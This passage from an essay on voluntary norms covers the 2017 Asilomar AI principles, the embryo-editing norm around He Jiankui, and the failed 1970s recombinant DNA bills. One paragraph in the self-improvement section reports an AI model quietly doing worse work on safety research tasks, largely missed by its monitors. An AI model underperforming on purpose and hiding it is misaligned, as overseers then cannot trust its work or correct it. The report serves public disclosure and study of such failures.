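Nobody can say whether the clause breaks the principle, because the principle sets no safety standards against which to judge corner-cutting. Later promises were more specific. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, which included testing models before release, reporting the models' capabilities and protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was little more than half the available points, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On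 protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Those zeros should be interpreted cautiously, because a company has good reasons not to describe its security in public, and the study could not credit precautions that no outsider had seen. But the companies had also promised to be open about their models, and the evidence on that promise is clearer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety information about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. Critics could accuse Google of breaking its promise because it had committed to publishing specific information. They could not have made the same case using the Asilomar principles, which did not specify what a company had to publish.

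### An arms race in autonomous weapons

No single person, company or government can break the principle on weapons, because an arms race takes at least two sides and each can blame the other. The only test is whether an arms race happened. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the principles, said at the time that one was already under way.

It has since become much more obvious. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, with the stated aim of countering China's advantage in numbers. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. On 28 September 2026, nearly ten years after Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and United Nations officials at a forum it had co-sponsored in New York had asked governments to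 start negotiating a binding treaty that November.

The guests had little influence over this. Slate Star Codex noted that most of them were American or European, and that the guests realised they lacked contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

Companies are a better test because several of their leaders attended. After employees protested a Pentagon contract, Google promised in June 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis, who had signed the Asilomar principles, co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He could still consistently say that an arms race should be avoided.

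Anthropic did accept a penalty. It asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A federal appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September. A California court had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

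This is the clearest case of an AI company giving something up over autonomous weapons, but it is weak evidence of the principles' influence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had been at Asilomar, so his conduct is a poor guide to how people who never went would behave, and his company was defending the terms on which it supplied its own product. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, saw the dispute as a reason for legislation, saying in February 2026 that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

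### Systems that improve themselves

The principle on self-improvement is among the firmest of the 23. Systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". In 2017 this was a remote possibility, so agreeing to the principle required almost nothing of the companies.

By late 2026 it described something close to their daily work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

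Google DeepMind has given conflicting answers on whether this counts as recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. A company could also argue that the principle covers only a system "designed" to improve itself, and that its own agents are general-purpose tools that happen to be good at AI research.

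"Strict" is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI has partly defined it. Its 2025 framework treats self-improvement as one of three main dangers and describes a level of ability at which the company would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is AI that can produce a new generation of models in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which is at least specific enough for outsiders to debate whether OpenAI has reached it.

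Laboratories' current control measures are imperfect. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, also from November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as making AI more capable. The company's monitors mostly missed this. Those measures are hard to call strict in any ordinary sense, but OpenAI found and published the problem itself, and the principle contains no standard that the company failed to meet.

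### Sharing the benefits

One of the Asilomar principles is that "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for free, so a company can say that it has met this principle. Hibbard pointed out that the wording might also fit a world in which people who lost their jobs receive small welfare payments while the owners of AI have enormous fortunes. A companion principle, that the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly", is also hard to violate because it doesn't specify what share anyone should receive.

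OpenAI once had a mechanism that critics could measure. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% in the company instead. The non-profit may be better off with the stake if profits stay too low to have reached the old cap. But if AI becomes as lucrative as the guests at Asilomar imagined, investors will keep far more than under the original arrangement.

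Greene had hoped that the winners would keep an agreement made before anyone knew who they would be. OpenAI changed its arrangement once it had become a likely winner. But the change broke no Asilomar principle, because OpenAI could still claim to be benefiting as many people as possible.

### Did later codes copy the wording?

Admirers and critics agree that the principles influenced later codes. Blue and Hogan think the principles helped set the agenda for later frameworks, which is part of what worries them. They argue that a small group used the meeting to promote its concern with the distant future and to keep the industry in control of AI.

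Similar wording alone can't prove that one code influenced another, because two codes that both call for safety and privacy may share a source or have reached the same common-sense view independently. The Asilomar organisers had built their list from earlier documents, and engineers' associations, Stanford and the White House had already published their own recommendations. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), a research institute at Harvard, interviewed Jessica Fjeld, who had led its comparison of such codes. She recalled them coming out "hot and heavy" from companies, governments and advocacy groups, and was struck by how far they converged.

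The 2017 list largely omits fairness, a common subject in other AI guidelines. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 documents and found transparency in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68. The Asilomar principles do not mention discrimination, and they use the word "fair" only once, in a question about updating legal systems. Their most distinctive subjects, superintelligence and self-improvement, are missing from the principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and that many governments have since endorsed. Asilomar more plausibly influenced the Beijing AI Principles of the same year, which warn against a "malicious AI race" and encourage research on the risks of superintelligence.

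Bartosch and colleagues credit the principles with two early effects: the University of Montreal's declaration on responsible AI and the 2018 boycott of the Korean university KAIST. The declaration is likely connected to Asilomar, since Yoshua Bengio, Montreal's best-known AI researcher, had spoken there, but the university consulted the public instead of relying on invited experts. Walsh, who organised the boycott, had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since before the meeting.

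The clearest example of later use comes from the institute itself. Its 2023 letter quoted the Asilomar warning that advanced AI might transform life on Earth and needs correspondingly careful planning. In 2026, a declaration that the institute supports repeated, almost word for word, the principle that it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm.

### From principles to prohibition

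On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Biologists in 1974 had paused before meeting to write rules, but the institute asked for a pause after its meeting, because the laboratories had not shown the care that the principles called for. More than 31,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that July.

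The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence went further than the Asilomar principles and, unlike them, did not need the support of 90% of the people at a meeting that included the AI companies. Although anyone could sign it, the heads of the leading AI companies did not. In March 2026 the institute joined trade unions, churches and campaign groups in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose supporters include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Bengio, Stuart Russell and several other guests from 2017 also endorsed it. The first row of the table compares the Asilomar wording with the 2025 statement, and the other rows compare it with proposals from the declaration that the institute put to voters.

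| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Later demand |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Develop it only for "widely shared ethical ideals" and everyone's benefit | Prohibit it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Self-improvement | "Strict safety and control measures" | Do not design systems that improve themselves autonomously |
| Harm | It should be possible to find out why | It should also be possible to find out who is responsible, and developers should be legally liable |
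| Control | People choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions | Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly |

The later demands are much easier to violate and to turn into law. The threshold had helped the institute obtain Hassabis's signature in 2017, because the resulting text required so little of his company. By 2025 the institute was asking companies to stop something they were doing, and it had to look for support elsewhere.

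The Future of Life Institute also looked to voters. Its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely American voters, of whom 69% favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it was safe and 9% disagreed. The institute wrote the questions, and some were not neutral. One offered a choice between an approach that protected children and held companies accountable and one in which "markets decide what works", and 80% chose the first. The gap on superintelligence is still far too large to be a sampling error. The institute concluded that the public wanted "rules with teeth, not industry self-regulation".

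## Human embryo editing: what happens when someone breaks the norm

In 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke a rule among biologists that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The rule was more specific than most of the 2017 AI principles, which are worded so loosely that nobody has clearly broken one.

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that a child carries the change and can pass it on. When doctors edit a patient's blood or liver cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. The usual tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which researchers adapted from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A strand of RNA guides an enzyme to cut a matching piece of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it disables the gene or copies in a new sequence. By 2015 anyone trained in molecular biology could use CRISPR, and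 researchers had already edited mice and monkeys with it.

CRISPR also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place or edited only some of an embryo's cells (mosaicism). A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Suppose ten cells in a 100-cell embryo have the wrong DNA. A test on five cells chosen at random will miss all ten 58% of the time, and the child's descendants may inherit the error.

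### Napa and Washington

The people who met in Napa on 24 January 2015 included Jennifer Doudna, a Berkeley biochemist who helped invent CRISPR editing, and Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had run the Asilomar conference forty years earlier. All the guests worked in the United States. Their article in *Science*, *A Prudent Path Forward* (Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues, 2015), recommended that scientists "strongly discourage" any attempt to make edited babies, even where the law might allow it, while scientific and governmental organisations discussed the implications. It also called for open research on how well CRISPR worked and for a larger international meeting.

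Some of the authors had a financial interest in CRISPR. Doudna had co-founded two companies that used it, and George Church of Harvard, who signed the article without having been in Napa, had co-founded one of them. But neither company depended on editing embryos, and a scandal over edited babies could have hurt the treatments they hoped to sell, so these authors gave up little by supporting the rule.

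In April a Chinese team reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The larger meeting opened in Washington that December. A committee of twelve, with Baltimore in the chair and three others from Napa among its members, wrote the closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). It called any clinical use of heritable editing irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met:

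- The relevant questions of safety and efficacy "have been resolved", after weighing the risks, the benefits and the alternatives.
- There is "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

Even then, a regulator would have to oversee the work. The committee counted clinical trials as clinical use and wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis".

The Washington committee asked for broad consensus, which is much harder to get than the discussion the Napa article had called for. But it did not explain how anyone would recognise such a consensus, or whether one country's would be enough. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* called the conclusion "inconclusive". A more hopeful news report, reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down*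 (2015), noted that the academies had no regulatory power, but predicted that scientists in most or all countries would accept their moral authority, as they had in 1975.

### The twins

He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5 in their embryos. CCR5 is the gene for a protein HIV usually needs to enter cells. In late November 2018 a journalist found the trial in a Chinese registry. He Jiankui then announced in online videos that twin girls had been born, and defended the experiment a few days later at the second international summit, in Hong Kong. A third edited child was born in 2019.

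He Jiankui did not think he was defying the scientific establishment. In February 2017, a report by the US academies had concluded that trials of heritable editing might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions, which no longer included broad societal consensus. He took the report as permission to proceed, and reportedly cited it when he sought ethics approval. In July 2018, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in London also concluded that such editing could be morally acceptable in some circumstances.

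The 2017 report was permissive, but this was still a bad reading of it. The report allowed editing only where there was no reasonable alternative, and clinics could already keep a father's HIV from reaching his child by washing the sperm. The Hong Kong committee also criticised the study's design, its secrecy and its failure to protect the people involved (National Academies, *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit*, 2018).

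### The people he told

Several American scientists had known about the project for months. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, told the Associated Press that he was present when volunteers gave consent, though his lawyers later denied that he had done any research on people. Stephen Quake of Stanford, another former supervisor, heard about the plan and later the pregnancy. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he would rather not be kept informed.

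Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard in February 2018 that the experiment would go ahead. Porteus says he told He Jiankui that it was reckless and expected him to consult senior colleagues in China. Porteus later sat on the Hong Kong committee that condemned the experiment.

None of these scientists is known to have told a regulator. They had some excuse, because He Jiankui had confided in them, they could not be sure he would succeed, and there was no obvious person to tell. A biologist who saw someone breaking the NIH Guidelines could at least report it to the funder. The Napa and Washington texts set limits for scientists but gave no guidance on what to do if a colleague broke them. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee recommended a reporting channel in 2021.

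### A court punishes the breach

Scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and more than a hundred in China signed a statement calling it crazy. A journal retracted an essay on the ethics of embryo editing that He Jiankui had published that same week. His university dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial investigators reported that he had forged ethics documents. The summit organisers could not impose any of these serious career penalties, and they had no grant to cancel.

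In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and imposed his heaviest punishment, three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (about $430,000). It gave two colleagues lighter sentences. China had prohibited the use of edited embryos for reproduction since 2003, but the rules carried no specific criminal penalty, so the court relied on a law against practising medicine without a licence.

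He left prison in 2022. NPR reporter Stein (2025) writes that he has gone "from repentant to defiant" and has vowed to resume work on edited babies.

### Did the norm fail?

Critics of the summits think the norm failed because it offered a path to permission instead of a ban. The Napa group hoped to identify "pathways to responsible uses of this technology, if any". Within days of learning about the twins, the Hong Kong committee declared it "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. It no longer asked for a broad consensus, and said only that public acceptability would probably vary from place to place. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, helped write both statements. In his Hong Kong talk, he recalled that prohibition "was really called for" in 2015, when nobody understood the science well enough, and then described three years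 of progress.

A rule that permits something once it is safe requires somebody to decide when it is safe. The summits left that decision to national authorities, but He Jiankui made it himself. A single scientist who is optimistic about safety can produce an edited child.

This explanation fits He Jiankui less well than the people around him. His experiment broke China's rules and failed the conditions in the report he relied on, so a firmer statement from Washington would probably not have stopped him. It might have affected Quake or Mello, who could think of the project as premature, whereas a ban would have plainly forbidden it.

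The opposite view is that the norm held. Almost no scientists defended the experiment, and Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* notes that no other case of babies from edited embryos is publicly known. The best test came in 2019, when the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos, first to protect against HIV and then to prevent an inherited form of deafness. Russia's health ministry said it was too early, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy.

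There are reasons to be careful about this evidence. Some of the restraint came from law. According to the 2015 Napa paper, most countries with advanced biology already banned heritable editing or regulated it tightly. A secret birth would also be hard to discover, and the world learned about the twins partly because the man responsible wanted credit.

The third reason is that few people had much to gain by breaking the rule. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos made by IVF and choose a healthy one. Editing helps most when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that, for 19 single-gene disorders, couples in this position account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The number is higher elsewhere, and perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa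 are certain to pass on sickle cell disease. But editing was still unreliable in 2019 and very few patients needed it, so most doctors gave up little by obeying the rule.

### The call for a moratorium

MIT Technology Review summed up the effect of the 2015 statement as "a fat lot of good that did". Some of the people who wrote it agreed that they needed something stronger. In March 2019 Lander, Baylis and colleagues published *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, which asked governments to promise not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period. The eighteen signatories included Berg, three other members of the Washington committee, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who invented CRISPR editing with Doudna.

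They wanted a temporary ban, with a first period that might last five years (Medical Xpress, 2019). A country could then allow a particular use if it gave public notice, openly evaluated the medical and ethical case, and found a broad consensus among its own people. Their proposal specified whose consensus counted, a question left open in 2015, but not how to measure that consensus.

Baltimore, Doudna and Daley did not sign the call for a moratorium. Berg and Baltimore had called for a pause together in 1974 and had both attended the Napa meeting, but they disagreed about calling for another pause. BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing* quotes Daley asking how long a moratorium should last and who would decide to lift it. He also worried that it might encourage legislators to prohibit all clinical work. Doudna did not want to "drive people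 into hiding".

Daley's first two questions had answers in the proposal, at least in outline. His third worry was that the rule might become too strong. Doudna's objection is harder to apply to He Jiankui, who hid his work even though there was no moratorium. Another opponent, quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, argued that a moratorium would not have deterred him, because he was already defying a clear scientific consensus. That is probably true of him, but the moratorium was also meant to commit governments.

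Some critics thought the proposal was too weak. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* welcomed it as the minimum necessary step but called for a legally binding international prohibition.

Governments never made the pledges. The US academies and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission instead, and the WHO convened its own committee. In 2020 the commission concluded that nobody could yet edit embryos reliably enough, and described which uses might come first if that changed. According to Undark, the commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm, before a pregnancy, that every cell had the right edit.

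### Ten more years

The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, again found that evidence on safety and efficacy was missing and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) and its American counterpart jointly called for something more definite, a 10-year moratorium (*Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They had first held a conference in Washington with scientists, patients, religious leaders and executives.

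Unlike the earlier summit statements, their proposal included penalties. Besides stronger laws, they wanted to deny money and academic rewards to researchers who defied the moratorium, and to restrict their access to equipment and materials. Companies and scientific societies could do some of this without waiting for governments to act.

The three bodies had an interest in the outcome. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, and they warned that a premature attempt at embryo editing could damage the credibility of the whole field. Unlike the biologists of 1974, they were mainly asking other people to stop. Their interest does not make them wrong about the danger, and it gives them a reason to keep enforcing the rule after public attention fades. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*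 (2025), and Smith and Hunt (2026) made the case again the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*.

The answer has been "not yet" since 2015, but the conditions for changing it have varied.

| Text | Position on edited babies | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Napa article, 2015 | Strongly discourage | Discussion among scientific and governmental organisations |
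| Washington summit, 2015 | Irresponsible | Safety and efficacy resolved, and a broad societal consensus |
| Hong Kong summit, 2018 | Irresponsible at this time | Lower risks, strict oversight, a compelling medical need and no reasonable alternative |
| Call for a moratorium, 2019 | None for about five years | After that, public notice, open evaluation and a national consensus |
| London summit, 2023 | Not ready | Evidence of safety and efficacy, and a finished public debate |
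| Three professional bodies, 2025 | None for ten years | Better tools, ethical agreement and adequate regulation |

### Companies that want edited babies

Entrepreneurs began to test the norm openly in 2025. That summer a New York company, Manhattan Project, became the first to announce that it planned to work towards edited babies, according to NPR (2025). Its co-founder Cathy Tie wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". The company, which renamed itself Manhattan Genomics, soon closed after a dispute between its founders. A Californian rival, Bootstrap Bio, had already closed in late 2025, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

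*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and was testing its methods on cells in September 2026. Its best-known competitor is Preventive, which has raised $30 million. Fortune (2025) names Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, among Preventive's investors. Preventive says it is still doing preclinical research, but it has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

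These companies can claim to respect the safety half of the 2015 condition. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, as arguing that editing could be one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe". Editing is still some way from being safe. According to ISCT's summary, the trade press reported in June 2026 that base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, fixed some mutations in human embryos but created others.

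Supporters cite opinion polls as evidence for the other half, broad consensus. Armstrong has cited polling by the Pew Research Center, and another company founder has cited Pew's 2020 survey, in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But Undark points out that in 16 of those countries most people also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The Washington committee never defined broad consensus, so each side can cite the survey question that supports its view.

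Some enthusiasts for embryo editing are not much interested in preventing disease. In June 2025 about 100 people, including scientists, investors and prospective parents, met at Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley. The organisers essentially applied the Chatham House Rule. Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, argued that choosing among IVF embryos already prevents most genetic disease, and that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby. Many experts doubt that editing could make babies smarter, because so many genes affect intelligence. Berry thought a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three professional bodies estimated that studying the risks properly would take much more than a decade.

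Church, who had signed the Napa article and has long been interested in genetic enhancement, spoke to the Lighthaven meeting by video. The article discouraged clinical attempts only while discussion continued, so he did not break his word by taking part, and most of the other participants had never made such a commitment.

Patents may restrain such companies more than the summits do. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several of the main editing methods, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to change the human germline. A company that broke those terms could lose the right to use its main tool. The NIH has similar leverage over the laboratories it funds. However, non-profit laboratories doing internal research do not need a written licence, and patents have little effect in countries where nobody enforces them.

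### Changes in the law

After the scandal, China made it a crime to implant edited human embryos, as BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports. Japan relied on guidelines that forbade the practice but carried no penalties (Science Japan, 2025), until its parliament passed a law on 17 July 2026 with sentences of up to ten years in prison. Basic research can continue, but researchers must submit their plans and wait 60 days, during which the government can order changes, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026).

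South Africa briefly seemed to be moving towards allowing heritable editing. Its 2024 research guidelines included a section on the practice that some readers took as permission. The ethics council responsible told the Daily Maverick (2024) that the wording might have caused confusion but the guidelines did not legalise the practice. The council has since withdrawn the section.

The United States has no permanent ban. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a paragraph to the annual spending law that stops the FDA from considering any trial involving edited embryos, and such a trial is illegal without the FDA's permission. Members of the House had drafted the paragraph months before the Washington summit, so it did not originate there.

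Because the ban is part of a spending law, it lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the relevant House subcommittee, left it out of his bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he accepted it again after hearing from colleagues, as a safeguard until other committees wrote something better. Those committees have not done so. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* finds the same ban in the spending proposals for 2027, but some people at Lighthaven were already talking about getting it removed.

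## How a meeting can delay or replace regulation

Congress has never made its yearly ban on trials of edited embryos permanent, but there is little sign that the gene-editing summits are the reason. Anyone who blames a meeting for the lack of a law has to explain how it could have prevented one. A meeting may produce a voluntary rule good enough that people stop asking for a compulsory one, give officials expert authority for thinking the danger is small, or answer a demand for limits with a promise of more discussion. Each of these can also happen for innocent reasons, because the voluntary rule may be adequate, the danger may be small, or nobody may yet know enough to write a sensible law.

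### Why a weaker rule can end a fight

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treat pre-emption as something companies do before the public has organised against them. People who want a law passed have to find one another, raise money and keep campaigning for years. Companies can avoid a strict law by regulating themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worth the effort.

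Suppose a statute on laboratory safety would be worth 10 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost the public 4. If the campaign were certain to succeed, it would leave the public 6 better off. If the laboratories adopt a voluntary rule worth 6.1 before the campaign starts, the public does slightly better by accepting it, but ends up with a rule worth 3.9 less than the statute. If the statute would have cost the laboratories 9 and the voluntary rule costs them 5, they save 4, and nobody has to pay for a campaign.

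The easier it is for the public to organise, the better the laboratories' offer has to be. If the statute is worth 10 to the public and a campaign costs 2, the voluntary rule must be worth more than 8. If the campaign costs more than 10, the laboratories need not offer anything. They can also offer less when the campaign might fail. If it costs 4 and has a 70% chance of winning the statute, and otherwise wins nothing, its expected value is 7 − 4 = 3, so the public will accept a rule worth 3.1 instead. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence of this in data on toxic chemicals, where companies cut their releases as membership in conservation groups rose.

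People also seem to react to voluntary rules as the model predicts. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes run by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. An industry whose companies all follow its own rules is therefore safer from legislation, even if those rules are not strict.

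The public does as well as the model predicts only if people know what they are giving up. If they accept a voluntary rule because they believe it is worth 6.1, but it is really worth 3, they get half of what a campaign would have won them. This can easily happen with a technical subject, because the people best able to judge the rule may be the ones who wrote it.

A voluntary rule may also lapse. Suppose the benefit of 6.1 is spread evenly over ten years and the laboratories abandon the rule after five. The public has then received a benefit of about 3 and must restart its campaign, perhaps after most of its supporters have moved on. Legislators can also repeal a statute, but only by winning a vote.

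The model also treats the public as one person. A technician who might catch an infection and a patient waiting for a new drug would value the same statute very differently.

### The bills of 1977 and 1978

Other federal agencies agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow the NIH Guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), but compliance was still voluntary for companies. Many people thought this relied too much on companies' goodwill. By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills on recombinant DNA, and they introduced fourteen more over the next few years. At the time, people in Washington assumed there would be a law and argued about what it would contain.

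Senator Edward Kennedy made the toughest of the leading proposals. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile magazine article. By early 1978 the House of Representatives was working on a much milder proposal. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, which Zimmerman wrote on behalf of the subcommittee that employed him, explained it to interested parties. The table compares both proposals with the Guidelines.

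| | NIH Guidelines | Kennedy's Senate bill, 1977 | House bill, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Federally funded researchers | Everyone | Everyone |
| Who would be in charge | NIH | A national commission of 11 | The health secretary |
| Penalties | Loss of grants | Loss of licence, and fines of up to $10,000 a day | Loss of health department grants, a $5,000 fine or a court order |
| Stricter local rules | Allowed | Allowed | Only if needed to protect health or the environment |
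| Duration | No end date | No end date | Two years |

Zimmerman says that nobody in Congress ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH's. A company already following the NIH Guidelines voluntarily would have needed the same cabinets and air locks under the bills. The bills differed from the Guidelines almost entirely in enforcement, adding the power to inspect companies and punish them.

### Who lobbied

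Many biologists opposed the Senate bill. In *Legislative the Laboratories*, Sullivan found it ironic that the bill was advancing just as some of the people who had first raised the alarm were becoming convinced that the work could be perfectly safe. These scientists were now trying to block its strictest provisions. Harlyn Halvorson, who led the American Society for Microbiology, was among the most active. One disputed provision was the make-up of the commission. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of its eleven members would not have been biologists.

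Late in 1977, signatories of the Berg letter drafted a statement against the Senate and House bills then under discussion. They argued that almost every country where this research took place now had guidelines, that laboratories had adopted them, and that a new bureaucracy would hold back basic research.

Some of the lobbying concerned money. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, written in August, Fornell (1977) told the health department's patent lawyer that he would much rather have the department in charge than Kennedy's commission. He thought a science-oriented agency would treat the "proprietary aspects of our programs" properly, and he asked to be kept informed so that his side could do its "lobbying bit".

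Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, after its biologists lost months to the halt in Cambridge. Chira, a student journalist, reported in *Red Tape and DNA* (June 1978) that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment weakened the override clause in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. The committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Staff members said the new bill contained procedural errors, and Representative Paul Rogers produced another version that restored the strong clause.

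Environmental groups fought that clause, and Kennedy agreed that a city should be free to set stricter rules. A White House official told Chira that Cambridge seemed to have found a workable compromise and that the administration would hate to override it.

### Why the bills died

In September 1977 Kennedy dropped his support for his own bill, saying that the evidence had changed since his committee approved it. The House bill got further. Chira's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill* reported that the committee approved it with only minor changes and kept the override clause. The committee published its report, including dissenting views, on 24 March 1978. The full House never voted on the bill, and it expired with that Congress.

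Zimmerman thought the 1977 bills failed because they contained too many administrative provisions. Each provision gave someone something to fight about, and the bills stalled under the many amendments. He also thought that the most vocal scientists misunderstood administrative law. He had worked on the legislation himself, so he had a reason to blame its administrative details and its critics. But his account fits the long dispute over local rules, which divided people who all wanted some kind of law.

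Another option required no new law. The health secretary already had the power to make rules against the spread of communicable disease, and the Environmental Defense Fund had suggested in 1976 that he use it to extend the Guidelines to everyone. Zimmerman reported that officials thought this would be legal but would set a bad precedent. When Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson raised the idea again in May 1978, the department replied that its lawyers feared the secretary would exceed his authority.

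### Was this pre-emption?

Part of the story fits the model well. In a statement, the Berg letter's signatories cited the existing guidelines as an argument against a statute, and no federal statute followed. The threat of a law also seems to have kept the voluntary rule strong. At the Senate hearing on the San Francisco insulin breach in November 1977, Stevenson warned the researchers that if regulation came, they would have brought it on all their colleagues. The NIH did not substantially relax the Guidelines until the end of 1978, soon after the threat ended.

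Jonathan King of MIT saw a connection between the proposals for looser rules and the bill. He told Chira that the NIH's director had said he wanted looser rules in place before any law took effect. An NIH spokesman denied any political motive and said the proposals were older than the bill. New evidence about safety could also explain the timing.

Other facts don't fit the model, in which people offer a voluntary rule to avoid a statute. Fredrickson, who ran the voluntary system, endorsed the House bill as "the most promising solution yet proposed", and Harvard hired a lobbyist to push for a version of it. If everyone who favoured a national law had agreed about Cambridge, Congress might well have passed one despite Asilomar and the Guidelines.

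The public probably lost less protection than the failure of sixteen bills suggests. Peterson recounts that Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. Losing the right to sell a product would have hurt a drug company far more than the House bill's $5,000 fine. But the policy did not cover companies making products such as industrial chemicals, and it gave no one the power to inspect private laboratories.

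### Bethesda, Falmouth and Ascot

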